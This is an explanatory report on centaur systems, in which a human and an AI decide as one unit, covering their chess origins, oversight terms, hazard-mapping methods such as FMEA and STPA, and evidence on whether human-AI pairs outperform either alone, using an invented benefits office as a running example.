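# Centaur systems: risks, oversight and transparency when a human and an AI decide as one unit

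## What a centaur system is and why its risks differ from those of its parts

A centaur system is a human and an AI whose contributions merge into a single decision. A doctor and a diagnostic model that together produce one treatment plan can form one. So can a caseworker and a chatbot that draft a ruling together, if nobody could afterwards separate the human's decision from the machine's output. The name comes from the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. In this report, "the pair" means the human and the AI together.

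Organisations build such systems in the hope that the pair will decide better than the human did alone. The risks are less obvious. Most safeguards for AI rely on a separate person to check the machine, but in a centaur that person is part of the system that needs checking.

### From chess to a general term

The idea behind centaur systems is older than the name. *Beyond Human and Machine* (2024), an article by the computer scientist Remo Pareschi on designing such systems, traces it to the computing pioneers J.C.R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 of a "symbiosis" between people and computers, and Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could augment a person's ability to solve complex problems.

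The first well-known trial of a centaur system was in chess. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a PC that ran the chess software of his choice. Kasparov called the format "Advanced Chess" and described it in a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books. A player thought of a plan, entered candidate moves into the engine (the program that calculates chess positions), looked at the replies it found, and then chose a move using both his own ideas and the engine's calculations.

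The engine prevented tactical blunders, leaving the players free to think about strategy. It also made them more evenly matched. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they drew the match 3–3, which Kasparov attributed to the machine cancelling his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games prove little, but they suggest that the strength of a pair cannot be inferred from the strength of the person alone.

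In 2005 the site Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and programs. *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reports that the winners were two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the machines, and concluded that a weak human with a machine can beat a strong human with a machine by using a better process.

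Players came to call these teams centaurs. A text quoted in *centaur / reverse centaur*, an August 2026 thread on a word-history mailing list, credits Kasparov with coining the term, but this is doubtful because his essay never uses it.

Any claim that a human-machine pair beats the machine alone should specify the period it covers. According to the abstract of *Modeling the Centaur*, a conference paper on human-machine teams, centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines from 2005 to 2008, but the record looks more mixed. ChessBase reported in 2006 that engines had dominated the second tournament, with some operators not intervening during the game. In a 2017 freestyle event, an engine playing alone finished first and the best centaur came third. The human's job had usually been to decide which program to trust when the programs disagreed, as the economics blog Marginal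 Revolution recalled in *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), and a program now makes that choice too. TechSpot puts the engine Stockfish at a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian former world champion.

The word "centaur" is now used well beyond chess. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, use it for hybrid models that build human intuition into an algorithm's learning. They also recount how Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, argued for "centaur" weapons systems that keep a human in control. Studies of office work use the word for one style of working with a chatbot. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, uses it only for arrangements in which the human leads, and uses "minotaur" for those in which the AI leads. The writer Cory Doctorow's "reverse centaur" is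 a human conscripted as the assistant to a dominant machine (publisher's text printed in Progressive Geographies, *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, 2026). The language model named Centaur, which researchers built to predict how people behave in psychology experiments, is unrelated to these uses.

### One unit or a team of agents

A human and an AI can work on the same task without forming a centaur. *Human-Artificial Interaction in the Age of Agentic AI* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2025) distinguishes centaurian systems from multi-agent systems by whether the members keep separate identities. In a multi-agent system, each member, human or artificial, stays a distinct entity and deals with the others through well-defined interfaces. In a centaurian system, the members form one decision-making entity with permeable internal boundaries. The paper compares a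 multi-agent system to an ecosystem and a centaurian one to an organism. In this comparison, a multi-agent system adapts when its members rearrange their relations, whereas a centaurian system adapts through changes inside the joined parts.

Saghafian and Idan draw a similar distinction by analogy with two firms, which can either form a partnership or merge. They regard most "human-in-the-loop" methods as partnerships, because the human and the AI remain separate and may or may not use each other's input. They count a system as merged only if the human's input changes the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and they doubt that ordinary prompting does this. That test is reasonable for someone who builds models, but for someone accountable for decisions it matters more whether the human and the AI merge when they decide, because that is when a wrong answer is either stopped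 or let through.

A hypothetical benefits office shows the difference. Its five officers grant or refuse 1,000 claims a month, about ten per officer per working day. An AI reads each file, proposes an outcome and drafts the reasons. The officer reads the draft, asks the AI questions, changes the wording or the outcome, and signs. The claimant receives a single letter with only the officer's name on it.

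The same office could run the same software as a multi-agent system. The officer would write her own assessment before seeing the AI's recommendation, a rule would settle any disagreement between them, and the file would hold both documents. In the centaur version, the officer and the AI work in one draft, and after twenty minutes no one, including her, could say which of them produced the decisive sentence. Most real offices will fall somewhere between the two. Borghoff and colleagues also expect mixtures, in which the AI handles routine tasks independently and integrates tightly with human experts on complex ones.

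### The basic terms

*Human oversight* means monitoring an AI, recognising its errors and being able to correct or stop it. All three are necessary, so an officer who can stop the AI but cannot tell when it is wrong does not oversee it.

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a paper on matching oversight to risk, uses three models of oversight: human-in-command, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. In common usage, a human *in the loop* has to act before each decision takes effect, as the benefits officer does when she signs. A human *on the loop* watches while the AI acts and can step in, as a supervisor would if the AI sent the letters itself and the supervisor followed them on a screen. A human *in command* decides whether to use the AI at all and for what, like a head of office who decides not to use it for appeals. These labels describe the human's position in the process, but not whether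 a person in that position would notice an error.

An *override* is a human decision that differs from what the AI proposed. People can override too little or too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when it is wrong. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

Two further terms describe results. Suppose the officers alone would decide 850 of the 1,000 claims correctly, and the AI alone would get 900 right. If the pair gets 880 right, it does better than the human alone, which is *augmentation*. If it gets 910 right, it does better than either alone, which is *synergy* (some papers say complementarity). At 880, the office would make fewer mistakes if the officers accepted the AI's proposals unchanged. There may still be good reasons other than accuracy to keep them involved, such as a claimant's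 right to a human decision.

Synergy does occur outside chess. Saghafian and Idan report that in work with the Mayo Clinic on post-transplant patients, a human-algorithm centaur performed best, the algorithm alone came second and the human experts came last. The result comes from Saghafian's own laboratory. It concerns a centaur in the strict sense, with human intuition built into the model, so it provides little evidence about an officer who edits a chatbot's draft.

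### Overseeing from inside

An overseer must be separate from what she oversees, just as an auditor should not keep the books she audits. To catch an error, she needs her own view of the case, a standard to judge the answer by, and the power to intervene. The benefits officer has that power, but her view of the case comes largely from the AI's summary of the file, and she has already read the AI's reasons for a refusal by the time she asks whether it is justified. The procedure assigns her to oversee the AI, but the unit she and the AI form together is what needs oversight.

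Designers of such systems know about the problem but disagree on how much it matters. In the journal version of *Human-artificial interaction in the age of agentic AI* (2025), Borghoff and colleagues write that blurred boundaries raise critical issues of accountability and transparency. They want traceable paths of action and clear places of control even in deeply integrated systems, and they propose keeping communication between the parts observable. Pareschi's earlier *Beyond Human and Machine* accepts an opaque AI component so long as the whole system functions. That may be enough for a trading system, whose profit and loss can be checked daily, but a benefits office owes its claimants reasons and may never learn that it wrongly refused someone who did not appeal.

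Three consequences follow from having the overseer inside.

**Errors of one part become errors of the whole.** When agents are separate, an error has to pass from one to the other, and the receiver can reject it at that point. A centaur has no fixed point for this check. Suppose the AI reads a claimant's monthly wage as weekly and so overstates their income about fourfold. It drafts a refusal on that basis, and the officer finds the reasoning sound and improves the wording. The officer can also introduce the error. If she confuses two files and tells the AI that the claimant lives with a partner, the AI writes a coherent refusal based on this, and her own mistake then looks to her like a finding.

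Adaptation can make such errors permanent. Jadad describes a leader who repeatedly overrides an AI in one class of cases. The system then adjusts its thresholds, and the leader refines his rules of thumb for judging its output. Jadad counts this as an improvement, which it is if the overrides were right, but otherwise the leader and the system would both learn the same mistake.

**The human's judgement is no longer independent evidence.** When two people reach the same answer separately, their agreement is a reason to believe it. In the benefits office, the AI is right with probability 0.90 and an officer alone with probability 0.85. If they judge separately and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of claims and both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. A claim has only two possible outcomes, so they also agree when both are wrong. They therefore agree on 780 of the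 1,000 claims each month, and are wrong on 15 of those 780.

Now suppose the officer sees the AI's proposal before she decides. She corrects 30 of its 100 errors and wrongly changes 20 of its 900 correct proposals. The pair gets 910 claims right, which is the synergy in the earlier example. But the officer and the AI now end up agreeing on 950 claims, and 70 of those are wrong.

| How the officer decides (invented figures) | Claims on which officer and AI agree | Wrong among these | Error rate when they agree |
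|---|---|---|---|
| Judges separately | 780 | 15 | 1.9% |
| Sees the AI's proposal first | 950 | 70 | 7.4% |
| Always follows the AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The officer's signature looks the same in every row, but in the last one it adds no information because the error rate is the AI's own. Separate judgement also gives the office 220 disagreements to recheck, which contain 85 of the AI's 100 errors. When the officer sees the AI's proposal first, there are only 50 disagreements, and they contain 30 of the errors.

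The 1.9% figure is a best case. Claims that are hard for officers are also hard for AIs, so even separate judges will share more errors than the multiplication implies. The middle row is still the troubling one, because that pair is more accurate than either of its members alone, yet their agreement is a poor guide to whether a given letter is right.

**Outsiders cannot see who decided.** The claimant, the tribunal and the auditor all see one signed letter. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey of risks in human-AI teams, calls it "authority confusion" when it becomes difficult to identify who owns the final decision. Jadad adds that the AI can come to lead as the system becomes more capable and people challenge it less, even though titles, committees and sign-offs stay the same. His paper is conceptual and has no data, so how often this happens is an open question. But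 the office's figures show that it would be hard to detect from outside. Someone who knows only that officers approved 950 of 1,000 proposals cannot tell whether the officers were attentive and the AI was right 95% of the time, or the officers were inattentive and the AI was less accurate.

### The expert with a tool

One objection to these concerns is that every expert with a tool is already such a unit, and society has coped with the risks. *Beyond Human and Machine* comes close to this view. It treats centaur systems as continuous with, for example, a civil engineer who surveys a site with aerial imagery and ground-penetrating radar, turns the data into drawings and chooses a design. It also compares the centaur model with the theory of the extended mind, which holds that a notebook or an instrument can be part of a person's thinking. If that is right, the engineer's judgement was never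 independent of her radar, yet we still hold her accountable for the design.

As the reply says, a person who relies on an instrument takes on its errors. Professions have learned to manage this through calibration, second opinions and liability. But AI changes the content of what the tool returns, in ways that weaken those practices.

An AI that advises a benefits officer differs from an instrument such as a radar in three ways. First, it proposes a decision. A radar gives a measurement to an engineer, who still has to decide what to build, but the AI answers the very question the officer is there to decide, so she can finish the job without forming a view. Second, it gives reasons for its answer. These come from the same source as the conclusion, so a misread wage will affect both, and reading the reasons carefully is a weaker check than it feels. Third, it adapts to the person using it.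 An engineer can test a radar on ground whose composition she knows and rely on the result for some time. An AI that responds to an officer's objections may answer her colleague differently, so a test with one officer may not hold for the other.

All of this predates language models. Lenders already take their answer from a credit score, and people over-trusted autopilots long before they could talk to them. The difference between a tool and a partner is therefore one of degree, and a workable place to draw the line is whether the program answers the question the officer has to decide. A program that gives her the claimant's earnings for last March is a tool, and she can check the figure against the payslip. It starts to share her job when it recommends that she refuse the claim.

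## Mapping who decides what and listing the hazards

To find out where a program begins to share in a decision, an organisation has to follow the work step by step and write down what it sees, because the program's name and the job title of the person who signs don't show it. The organisation can then search the resulting map for hazards.

### Drawing the map

Start by listing every step from framing the question to issuing the decision, including the steps that nobody in the office thinks of as decisions. For each one, record:

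- who acts: a person, the AI, or both in the same draft
- what each of them sees in practice (an officer who may open the full file but normally reads the summary sees the summary)
- who moves first, because whoever moves second reacts to something already on the screen
- who can stop the step, and until when
- what learns from the result: the AI, the officer, the management or nobody

Watching officers handle a dozen real claims is a better basis for the map than the procedure manual, which will leave out the shortcuts. The map for the invented benefits office might look like the one below, which includes appeals because they are the main way the office could learn that it was wrong.

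| Step | Who acts | What each sees | Who moves first | Who can stop it | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose which claims the AI handles | Head of office | Head: supplier's test results | Head | Head | Nobody, unless someone schedules a review |
| 2. Sort claims into a quick and a full queue | AI | AI: form and file. Officer: queue label | AI | Team leader, who sees only totals | Nobody |
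| 3. Summarise the file | AI | AI: every page it can read. Officer: summary | AI | Officer, if she opens the file | Nobody |
| 4. Propose an outcome and draft reasons | AI | AI: summary and rules. Officer: draft | AI | Officer | AI, within this claim only |
| 5. Settle the outcome | Officer and AI | Both: draft. Officer: also her phone calls with the claimant | AI | Officer | Officer, through habit |
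| 6. Send the letter | Software | Software: signature. Claimant: letter | Officer, by signing | Officer, until the evening post | Nobody |
| 7. Hear an appeal | Tribunal | Tribunal: full file and letter | Claimant | Tribunal | Head of office only |

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, draw this kind of map as a diagram with one lane for the human and one for the machine. Each arrow between the lanes marks an interaction, and they look for failures there.

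The map should also include the people who watch the process from outside. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that separates a task layer, where people work with the AI, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. In its example of an AI that looks for bleeding in head scans, the radiologist who reviews the AI's flags is in the task layer. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for declining performance.

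The separation is not strict, since they also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as real-time oversight. For a centaur system, it is safer to fill in the oversight layer without reusing any name from the task layer. If that leaves the benefits office with nobody to enter, the lack of a separate overseer is the first hazard to list.

### How a clerical step settles the outcome

Steps 2 and 3 affect how much time officers spend on each claim, even though they look administrative. Suppose officers spend 15 minutes on a claim in the quick queue and 90 minutes on one in the full queue, and the AI sends 600 of the month's 1,000 claims to the quick queue. The AI has not refused any claims at that point, but those 600 claimants will get a sixth of the officer time the others get. If the AI puts a difficult claim in the quick queue by mistake, the officer also has less time to notice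 other problems with it.

The summary can matter even more. Suppose that 40 of the AI's 100 monthly errors begin there, because the AI missed or misread a page, and that officers open the original file for one claim in ten. They could then discover about 4 of those 40 errors. They would miss the other 36 however carefully they read the draft, because the summary, the proposal and the reasons all agree with each other. Even perfect officers would catch at most 64 of the 100 errors. Opening more files would raise that limit, but training officers to read more critically would not.

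*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review published by the French data protection authority, describes a case in which a preparatory step became the decision. The German company SCHUFA supplied banks with a score of each client's creditworthiness. Bank employees were formally responsible for checking the score and deciding whether to lend, but in practice they systematically followed it. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the score itself amounted to an automated decision. A map based on job descriptions would have placed the decision at the bank instead of at the earlier scoring step.

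### Communication spaces and Petri nets

A table is enough for most offices. The software's developers may want a version precise enough to check by computer, and Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi provide one in *Human-artificial interaction in the age of agentic AI*. They divide a system into three layers, which they call communication spaces. The surface layer, which includes screens and sensors, handles contact with the outside world. The observation layer translates and routes messages. The computation layer makes the decisions.

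In the benefits office, the claim form, the officer's screen and the letter belong to the surface, while sorting and summarising belong to the observation layer. The paper describes that layer as doing "light coordination", and the office would too. The paper also suggests that raw data must never skip the translation step. This rule is sensible for a drone's sensor readings, but in the benefits office it would keep the original payslip from the officer. The designer should therefore add a second route that brings her the scanned page.

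They use Petri nets, diagrams of processes in which several things happen at once, to describe how messages move. A *place*, drawn as a circle, holds *tokens*, which stand for things such as messages or tasks. A *transition*, drawn as a box, is an event. It can fire only when every place that feeds it holds a token, and firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. In a *coloured* Petri net, tokens also carry data, and a transition can have a *guard*, a condition the data must meet.

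Their own example is a transition called "Assign Task", which fires only when it has a planning token from a language model and an approval token from a human. The equivalent for the benefits office has three places: proposals waiting (*p*), human answers waiting (*a*) and letters issued (*i*). The transition "issue decision" takes one token from *p* and one from *a*, and adds one to *i*. For a single claim, the state (*p*, *a*, *i*) changes as follows:

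1. The AI finishes its proposal: (1, 0, 0). Nothing can fire, because *a* is empty.
2. The officer answers: (1, 1, 0). The transition can now fire.
3. The letter goes out: (0, 0, 1).

Each letter uses up one answer, and no other arrow leads to *i*. So if the net starts empty, *a* + *i* always equals the number of answers officers have given. This means *i* can never exceed that number, so no letter leaves without a human answer.

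The guard should require both tokens to carry the same claim number, or an answer on claim 412 could release the letter for claim 413. It should also require both to refer to the same version of the file, in case a new payslip arrives after the officer has answered.

The proof shows that a human acted, but not that she judged the claim. An officer who clicks "accept" two seconds after the draft opens produces the same token as one who has spent an hour on the file. The designer can require further tokens, such as one that appears only when the officer opens the original documents. That removes one shortcut, but she can still open them without reading them. The proof also covers only the net. If the real software has a bulk-approval button that the designer left out of the net, letters can go out in ways the net does not allow.

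### Monotonic and non-monotonic designs

A map of who decides what describes the process at one moment. In *Beyond Human and Machine*, Pareschi instead classifies centaur designs by what happens to the abilities the process had before the AI arrived. A *monotonic* design keeps or extends those abilities, while a *non-monotonic* design may lose some of them in return for something new. He recommends monotonic designs for healthcare, law and infrastructure, where people depend on predictable results, and sees non-monotonic ones as better suited to art and design.

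His test comes from the Liskov substitution principle in software engineering. Under this principle, replacing a component with a more specialised version must not break the program. The new component has to accept the inputs the old one accepted and return results the rest of the program can still rely on.

To apply this to the benefits office, suppose the AI now writes the file summaries that a clerk used to write, and nothing else has changed. Can the AI handle everything the clerk could, including a handwritten letter or a crooked photo of a payslip? Does "income: 400" in the summary still mean what it meant when the clerk wrote it? If the AI mistakes a monthly wage for a weekly one, the summary would pass a format check because there is a number in the right box, even though the number no longer has the same meaning.

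A higher average can also hide new errors. If officers alone got 850 claims right and the pair gets 880 right, the gain of 30 may consist of 30 newly right claims, or of 90 newly right and 60 newly wrong. In the second case, the office has lost some abilities. Only a claim-by-claim comparison can distinguish the two cases. Pareschi himself accepts that healthcare may need more than the substitution test, and points to a separate procedure for assessing ethical problems.

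A monotonic design can also drift into a non-monotonic one. Pareschi's example is an artist who looks at the world, writes prompts and has an image generator carry them out. Her perception keeps the output tied to what she meant. If someone adds a program that turns images into text and feeds that text directly to the generator, no human interprets the world any longer, and the results become much harder to predict.

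The benefits office could drift in the same way without anyone proposing a redesign. In the first year, the AI drafts letters from a clerk's summaries. A year later it also writes the summaries, and then it starts sorting the queue. After each change, the next step still receives a document in the expected form. By the end, no person routinely reads what the claimant sent in.

Changing the model can change how decisions are made, even if the process around it stays the same. In their case studies of AI systems, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024, *From Silos to Systems*) repeatedly found losses that arose after retraining, an update or wider use had outpaced the existing safeguards. The office should therefore redo the affected rows of the map and repeat the claim-by-claim comparison whenever the model, its instructions or the type of claim changes.

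### Three ways to search for hazards

Methods for turning a map into a list of hazards differ mainly in where they start. A small office could sort its uses of AI by risk, then analyse the interactions in the riskiest ones, and then score individual failures to decide what to fix first.

The quickest method is **sorting uses by the human involvement they need**. *AI and Human Oversight* rates each use on the AI's influence, meaning the weight of its output relative to other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. Bank loans rate high on both, so the paper recommends a human in command. Predicting which students will struggle rates high on influence and medium on consequence, so it needs a human in the loop. Appointment scheduling rates medium on influence and low on consequence, so it needs only a human on the loop.

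The matrix's categories are less exact than they look. Elsewhere the same paper puts credit approval under human-in-the-loop review, and two oversight models both cover medium risk. These ambiguities hardly affect the benefits office as a whole, because it rates high on both scales. Rating a step in isolation is a greater danger. The map shows that queue sorting determines how much attention each claim gets, but someone rating that step alone could think it was much like appointment scheduling.

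In **failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)**, analysts go through the steps and identify how each could fail. They usually score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores into a risk priority number. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, applied FMEA to a system that plans radiation therapy automatically, with hospital staff reviewing the plans. They asked four language models to suggest failures, removed duplicates and irrelevant ones, and kept 79 that two earlier expert analyses had missed.

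The human experts scored only three of the 79 hazards above 125, the threshold for high risk, and all three concerned people's roles. The highest-scoring hazard was that staff skip the quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it (360). The other two were that everyone silently leaves responsibility to someone else (256) and that nobody has the job of validating the outlines the AI draws on the scan (192).

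Two groups of users in South Africa reviewed the ten highest-scoring failures. They found these three risks plausible but said their own safeguards reduced the likelihood. They had never encountered most of the ten failures in their own practice. The result shows where experts expect trouble, which is weaker evidence than a count of accidents, but it is still a reason to look for steps on the map that have no named person.

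Hazards with equal scores can need different remedies. In the same study, staff misunderstanding their training scored 9 × 8 × 1 = 72, and a mismatch between two versions of a plan scored 6 × 2 × 6 = 72. The first is severe, common and easy to notice, while the second is rare and easily missed.

A score can also depend on an unstated assumption about the human. A simplified analysis in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives a wrong prediction from an unreliable model a detection score of 10, the worst possible. At the next step, where a doctor interprets the output, faulty AI output gets a detection score of only 2, which assumes that the doctor will nearly always notice the fault. Multiplied by a likelihood of 6 and a severity of 10, that gives a risk of 120. If the doctor tends to go along with the AI and the detection score should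 be 8, the risk is 480.

Larwood and colleagues apply failure analysis to the interactions between the human and the AI. In their invented example, an AI recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller, who cannot make sense of it in time. She may start ignoring the AI, or follow its recommendations without understanding them. They also trace the problem back to unusual data or to a recommendation that changes with every small change in the input.

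The benefits office can use simple tests to investigate some questions about a machine's behaviour. Staff can run the same file twice, change one figure slightly, or submit a rare type of claim, and see whether the proposal changes when it should not.

**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** starts from the harm to avoid. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can arise from unsafe interactions between components even if none of them has failed. In the benefits office, the AI could accurately summarise every page it could read, the officer could correctly apply the rules to that summary, and the claimant could still lose her rent money because of a page that neither the AI nor the officer had seen.

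The analysis has four steps. The analyst names the losses and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then draws who controls what and what feedback comes back. Next, she examines each control action for ways in which it could be unsafe. For the action "officer approves a refusal", these might be:

- she approves it although the summary omits a payslip
- she fails to approve a justified refusal, and payments continue that the claimant will have to repay
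- she approves it too early, before the employer has replied
- she leaves a standing approval for one type of refusal in force after the rules have changed

Finally, the analyst asks how each could happen. For example, the officer might believe that the AI reads handwriting, or have no way of knowing that it skipped a page.

Rismani and colleagues tested these steps on three AI systems, including an alarm for blood infections in premature babies that was under development in the Netherlands. The alarm was meant to advise doctors, but the researchers argue that if a hospital requires doctors to use it, the analyst should draw it as controlling them. The AI in the benefits office could also come to control the officers, even without such a rule, if they had to justify every override in writing but could accept its recommendation with one click.

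In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) identified five hazards when a doctor works with a diagnostic AI: relying too heavily on the AI, rejecting its advice too readily, unclear explanations, breakdowns in communication, and a mismatch between the doctor's understanding and the AI's output. They deliberately left out poor data and faulty algorithms, so a hospital would need another method for those. Their first safety constraints mostly restate the hazards. For example, one says that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system. Such a rule protects nobody until it leads to a change in the screen or the workflow, and their later design guidelines are meant to bring about those changes.

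Standard STPA can miss problems that arise when several controllers share authority. Kopeikin's MIT doctoral thesis (2024) extended it to look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Applied to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, the extended method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This supports using it where a human and an AI work on the same draft, although finding more causes may not prevent more accidents. The related study *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applied another extension of STPA to a Norwegian military drone programme in which observers had seen unclear roles and conflicting intentions between operators and drones.

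### The hazard list

A hazard list is useful only if someone can tell when a hazard has occurred, so each line needs a cause and a visible sign. The list below is for the invented benefits office. Some of the organisational causes listed, such as unclear escalation and weak control of changes, also appear in the failure analysis in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026).

| Group | Hazard | Cause | Visible sign |
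|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | One group of claimants faces more wrongful refusals | Past decisions that shaped the AI were biased, and officers share the bias | Successful appeals cluster in that group |
| Ethical | The human decision exists only on paper | Officers treat the proposal as the outcome | Months with almost no overrides |
| Ethical | The letter gives reasons that do not fit the claimant | The AI writes fluent standard text | Identical paragraphs for different circumstances |
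| Ethical | An officer takes the blame for an error she could not have seen | She signs without access to the evidence | Complaints name her for mistakes made in the summary |
| Technical | The summary omits a decisive page | Poor scan, handwriting or a very long file | None, unless someone reads the original |
| Technical | The same claim gets different proposals | The AI's output varies at random | Repeat runs disagree |
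| Technical | Unusual claims go wrong more often | They differ from the cases used to build or test the AI | Corrections cluster in rare claim types |
| Technical | An update changes the outcomes | The supplier replaces the model | The refusal rate jumps on a particular date |
| Organisational | Nobody checks a step | Each person assumes that another does | The map has no name for that step |
| Organisational | Officers approve without reading | Too many claims, too little time | Approvals take less time than reading the draft |
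| Organisational | Officers ignore good advice | Earlier proposals were wrong or confusing | Overrides rise while the AI's accuracy holds steady |
| Organisational | Doubtful claims have nowhere to go | No clear route to a senior colleague | Difficult claims wait, or officers guess |
| Organisational | The same mistake keeps returning | Appeal results never reach the officers | Tribunals overturn similar refusals repeatedly |

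The omitted page is a *silent defect*, an error in the AI's work that no failed check or warning reveals. The office has to find another way to detect such errors, for instance by having someone read the original documents for 50 randomly chosen claims a month. If 4% of summaries contain a silent defect, a sample of 50 will include two defective summaries on average, but in about one month in eight it will include none. A single clean sample therefore does not show that the summaries are sound.

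## Testing whether the pair outperforms the human or the AI alone

The hazard list shows where the benefits office could go wrong, but not whether pairing its officers with the AI is worthwhile. To find out, the office has to compare how officers alone, the AI alone, and the two together decide the same claims.

### The three-arm test

Researchers call each of these an arm of the test. Many trials leave out the AI-alone arm, so they can show augmentation but not synergy, which requires knowing how the AI performs by itself.

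*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that show why a test should also measure the AI alone. In the first, people looked for fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 73%. In the second, people classified images of birds. They scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the pair scored 90%. Only the bird task produced synergy, meaning that the pair outperformed both the human and the AI. Without the AI-alone scores, the hotel task would look like the greater success, because working with the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points there and by 9 in the bird task.

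Leaving out the AI-alone arm can also hide how capable the AI is. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so comparing only the two groups of doctors would have made the model look much less useful than it could be.

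The benefits office could run its own test as follows:

1. Collect past claims in their usual mix. Two senior officers who have not seen the AI's proposals read the original files and agree on the correct outcomes.
2. Each officer decides half of her test claims alone and half with the AI, using the normal screen and time limits. She never sees the same claim twice.
3. The AI proposes an outcome for every claim, and the office scores these proposals as if it had sent them out unchanged.
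4. The office keeps the results claim by claim as well as the totals.

### What the experiments have found

To combine trials that measure different things, such as accuracy, speed or writing quality, researchers convert each result into a number called Hedges' *g*. They subtract the comparison group's mean score from the pair's and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Because small samples exaggerate the result, they then reduce it, by about 4% when each group has ten people. Where a lower score is better, as with error rates, they reverse the sign, so a positive *g* always means the pair did better.

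By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 2.5 points.

The largest review so far, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, the human-AI pairs did better than humans alone, with *g* = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 54 of the 451 experiments, which supplied 171 of the effect sizes, also tested the AI alone. In those, the pairs did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone, with *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

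The same team had found this pattern in a 2024 study of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older, non-generative AI. Every experiment tested the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The two reviews share almost no studies, so the pattern has held across two generations of the technology.

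Results varied widely around these averages. In the 2024 study, pairs outperformed both the human and the AI when the human was the stronger of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the invented benefits office, the AI is more accurate than the officers, which puts the office in the group where pairs did worse than the AI alone. Pairs also did worse on decisions between fixed options, such as granting or refusing a claim (−0.27), than on creative tasks (0.19, though this gain could be due to chance).

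The 2026 review again found that people gained most from the AI when it was stronger than they were (*p* = 0.007), which happened mainly in decision tasks. Pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, whether compared with the human alone (*p* = 0.005) or with the better of the two working alone (*p* = 0.031). People also improved more when the AI explained its output (*p* = 0.002), and crowdworkers improved less than other participants (*p* < 0.001).

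These factors are only leads for further research. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor separately, although the factors overlap between experiments, and did not correct for the number of factors tested. About one in twenty irrelevant factors would reach *p* < 0.05 by chance, so the evidence linking synergy to dividing the work is weak.

Neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office, because more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over humans alone, so the average gain of 0.53 may be too high. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks the average loss against the better of the human or the AI alone from −0.35 to −0.20. Comparing the pair with whichever of the two scored higher also puts the pair at a slight disadvantage, because the higher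 score is more likely to have benefited from luck.

AI agents carried out the review. They searched 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and extracted results from the 420 papers that qualified. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from a different model family rechecked another 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no such errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten.

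Most experiments test beginners, which is another reason for caution. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 study. Participants typically did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice, and never learned which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on outcomes. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the pair's effect size (*g*) was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and no experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback, so this is at most a hint that feedback helps. The benefits office could still easily let officers practise on claims with known outcomes before the test begins.

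### When an override pays off

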